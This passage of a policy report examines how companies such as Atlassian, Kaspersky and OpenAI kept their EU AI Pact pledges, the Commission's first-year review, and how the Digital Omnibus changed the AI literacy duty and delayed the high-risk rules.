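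The software company Atlassian, which also signed at the launch, made five pledges. Two went beyond the core commitments: to give business customers clear information about its AI, and to design its AI systems so that users recognise them as AI. Both are fairly easy to check, because customers can read the documentation and users of Rovo, the company's AI product, can see whether it is recognisable as AI.

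A year later, Atlassian published *From Pledges to Practice*, a report on its actions, achievements and lessons under the five pledges. It also updated its template for reviewing new technologies, drawing on what it described as hundreds of internal reviews. Other companies can use the template too, which makes it one of the more useful results of a signatory's work.

Kaspersky joined in November 2024 and made three additional pledges, according to the South African news site IT-Online. The company promised to assess foreseeable risks to the rights of people affected by its AI systems, to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and to inform employees about AI systems used at work. Outsiders can easily check the second pledge and employees could check the third, but outsiders could see the risk assessment only if Kaspersky published it.

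*Going beyond the baseline*, Shlychkova and Fonarev's account of Kaspersky's first year in the Pact, describes many activities but gives little detail on most of these pledges. The clearest result is a mandatory online AI course for all employees, which directly addresses the core commitment on AI literacy. Kaspersky also published guidelines in six languages on developing and using AI systems securely, and launched a course on the security of large language models.

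Some of Kaspersky's other work has little to do with its pledges. The literacy commitment covers people who work with a company's own AI systems, but Shlychkova and Fonarev also count a training programme for teachers and parents, and workshops for small businesses in Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Kaspersky presented its guidelines at a conference in 2024, so it had probably written most of them before it joined the Pact in November.

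The account shows that Kaspersky trained its staff but offers little other evidence that the company kept its promises. It gives no results for the mapping of high-risk systems or for any of the three additional pledges, though Kaspersky may have done this work without describing it.

Jus Mundi, a legal research company and early signatory, disclosed even less about its commitments. *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary* (Lam, 2026), written by its communications and AI ethics officer, described the company's membership as a commitment to responsible AI and mentioned its training for legal professionals, but listed no additional pledges or results.

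These are only four companies, and those that write about their pledges probably have more progress to report than those that don't. Kaspersky is the only one of the four that joined later. It promised more than OpenAI and about as much as Atlassian, but one company is too few to tell whether later signatories were generally more ambitious than the first ones.

### The Commission's review after one year

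On 15 December 2025, the day of the Brussels event, the European Commission published a short review of the Pact's first year. The AI Office had received 105 reports from signatories. The Commission wrote that all signatories had started internal processes to meet the core commitments, that more than half had gone further, and that the reports showed "strong progress on AI literacy".

The 105 reports covered fewer than half of the more than 230 signatories at the time, but many companies had joined during 2025 and were not yet due to report, because companies report only after twelve months. The Pact had more than 130 signatories by November 2024, according to SAS, so at most about 80 percent of the companies that had been in it for a year had reported.

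That is a decent response for a voluntary scheme. But the Commission wrote that the remaining reports would arrive twelve months after companies joined, which implied that none were overdue, when about 25 or more probably were. Some of these may only have been late, and others may not have been due yet, because the pledge text counts the deadline from when a company's commitments are published, which may have been some time after it signed. In July 2026, the Commission's page had no newer count.

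The claim that all signatories had started work is harder to accept. More than 120 of them had not yet submitted a report, and the Commission does not explain how it knew what those companies were doing. It may have counted signing as the start of the process, or asked companies in some other way. Starting an internal process also requires little, since a single meeting about AI governance could count.

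The reports that arrived were the companies' own accounts of their work, and the Commission mentions no outside check on them. Its review also gives no figures for the mapping of high-risk systems, such as how many companies had finished it or how many systems they had found. Those figures would have been the most useful results to publish, because they would have shown how much work the Act's strictest rules were likely to create.

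### More than half, twice

The Commission's claim that "more than half" of signatories went beyond the core commitments does not show whether later signatories promised more than the earlier ones. The Commission had used the same phrase at the launch, Euronews reported. It could have written "more than half" both times even if all of the roughly 115 launch signatories had made additional pledges and almost none of the later ones had.

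The European Commission also seems to have used the phrase for different things. At the launch it meant companies that had chosen optional commitments, and it seems to mean the same in the December article. But on the accompanying page of key figures, the Commission describes the "more than 50%" as signatories that contributed to good practices and free training on AI literacy, helped smaller companies, or adapted their data protection processes to the AI Act. None of these activities is on the Pact's list of optional commitments, so a company could do all three without making any additional pledges.

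### What companies found easy and difficult

The reports give more detail on the practical side of compliance. Many companies adapted tools and procedures they had built for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to Lam's account of the discussion at the December event, companies also used their cybersecurity teams and needed people from several departments to find and assess AI systems. Larger companies shared tools and expertise with smaller ones.

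Literacy was probably the easiest commitment to meet because training staff benefits companies whatever the law requires. Participants at the event discussed research from the London School of Economics in which employees using AI tools saved about five hours a week without training and eleven hours with it. Gains like these give companies a good reason to train staff anyway, so the progress on literacy is weak evidence that the Pact changed what they did.

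Training also produced one of the Pact's few public results, the Commission's repository of AI literacy practices. It contains examples of how organisations train their staff and draws largely on signatories' experience. According to Shlychkova and Fonarev, the Commission selected work from 40 organisations, including Kaspersky.

Companies also reported struggling to make people inside and outside the organisation aware of the Act, to balance innovation with compliance and to understand how the Act fits with other laws. They worried about how AI would develop and how regulators would treat it. They also needed technical standards and official guidance in good time.

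The complaint about standards was justified. The EU's standards bodies missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025, for delivering the standards for high-risk systems. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, according to a European Parliament research service briefing that draws partly on European Commission data. A company that signed in September 2024 and wanted to prepare for the high-risk rules therefore had to work two years without knowing exactly what regulators would accept.

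### When a pledge repeats the law

AI literacy was the first of the three core commitments to become a legal duty. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has required companies that provide or deploy AI systems to train the people who work with them, so a pledge to prepare early lost most of its purpose after that date. HCLTech, for example, announced its signature three months later, in May 2025. Nearly all of the 58 companies that appeared on the list after April 2025 had probably also signed after the duty took effect.

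Signatories pledged less on AI literacy than the AI Act required. They promised to make best efforts to "promote" it, while the Act required them to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of it. The pledge may still have prompted some companies to act, because authorities did not start enforcing the duty until August 2026.

Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes the Commission's November 2025 proposal to stop making AI literacy mandatory for companies. A month later, the Commission presented literacy as the area where the Pact's signatories had made strong progress. If the proposal had passed unchanged, the literacy pledge would again have gone beyond what the law required.

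Lawmakers amended the proposal before passing it, keeping the AI literacy duty in a milder form, according to KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a German learning platform. Under the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This brings the law closer to the pledge, which only committed signatories to promoting AI literacy. The amended article also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, similar to those it had already collected in the repository.

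### The delay of the high-risk rules

The change to the literacy duty was a small part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which affected the Pact mainly by postponing the rules for high-risk systems. EU governments and members of the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Foo reported in *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules* that the deal moved the rules for uses such as biometrics and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

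Parliament approved the text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the governments did so on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July (ERTICO, *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*), six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply.

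*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the Omnibus deferred only one of the Act's transparency duties, the duty to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Legal duties on the Pact's main subjects therefore took effect or will take effect at different times.

| Subject of the pledge | When the matching legal duty applies |
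|---|---|
| AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025; milder since 27 July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Labelling deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-detectable marking of AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems; since 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Human oversight and logging in high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring; from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

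For a company that signed at the launch, the pledges on high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring were originally due to last about 22 months but will now last about 38. In principle this makes them more valuable, because the legal rules on these systems will not protect the public in the meantime. But signatories agreed to report only once, after twelve months. A company that reported in December 2025 can go almost two more years, until the rules apply, without telling anyone whether it has continued the work.

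The Pact will now stay open for signature until August 2028 instead of August 2027. A company that signs at the end of 2026 promises less than the first signatories did, because the literacy and transparency duties already apply to it. It can still promise early work on high-risk systems, where preparation is hardest and matters most to the people affected.

The Pact was meant to get companies to comply early, but also to show the AI Office where compliance was difficult. The European Commission wrote that signatories' feedback, including on the cost of compliance, contributed to the proposed Omnibus, and the resulting law lets companies comply later.

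It is unclear how much the signatories' feedback mattered, because the Commission has not disclosed which companies asked for what, and businesses outside the Pact were also lobbying for simpler rules. Foo reported that critics saw the result as Europe giving in to large technology companies. Kaspersky, which commented on the proposal in addition to its work under the Pact, wanted the rules to distinguish high-risk AI from systems used for protection. That may be reasonable, but it would also suit Kaspersky, which sells cybersecurity software.

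### Do early signatories keep their promises better?

No one appears to have compared how well early and late signatories of the Pact kept their pledges. The closest evidence comes from the United States, where leading AI companies began making eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, covering AI safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

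The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offered rewards for finding flaws in its AI systems. They gave a point only if the company's own public documents showed that the answer was yes. The average score was 53 percent.

| When the companies signed | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
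| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

Earlier signatories generally did better, but probably not mainly because of when they signed. The first two groups signed only two months apart, and both had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Six of its seven members belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and those six averaged 74.4 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, below the average of the companies that signed in September. Apple's low score is also weak evidence about late signatories in general, because Apple is a single company and had only five months to publish anything.

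There are other reasons not to assume the pattern holds for the AI Pact. The White House commitments were mostly about advanced AI models, which the Pact does not cover, and most of the Pact's signatories are very different from the companies in the study. The scores also measure what companies disclosed, so a company that did the work without disclosing it would score badly. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3 percent, yet announced only the minimum under the Pact, so the number of pledges a company makes is a poor guide to how open it will be about its work.

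One of the study's recommendations does apply to the Pact. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for creating no way to monitor the commitments, and proposed that companies publish a report after six months on what they had done to meet each one. The AI Office at least asks for a report after a year. But the Commission's summary of the 105 reports does not name the companies behind its findings, so readers cannot use it to check whether a particular signatory kept its pledges.
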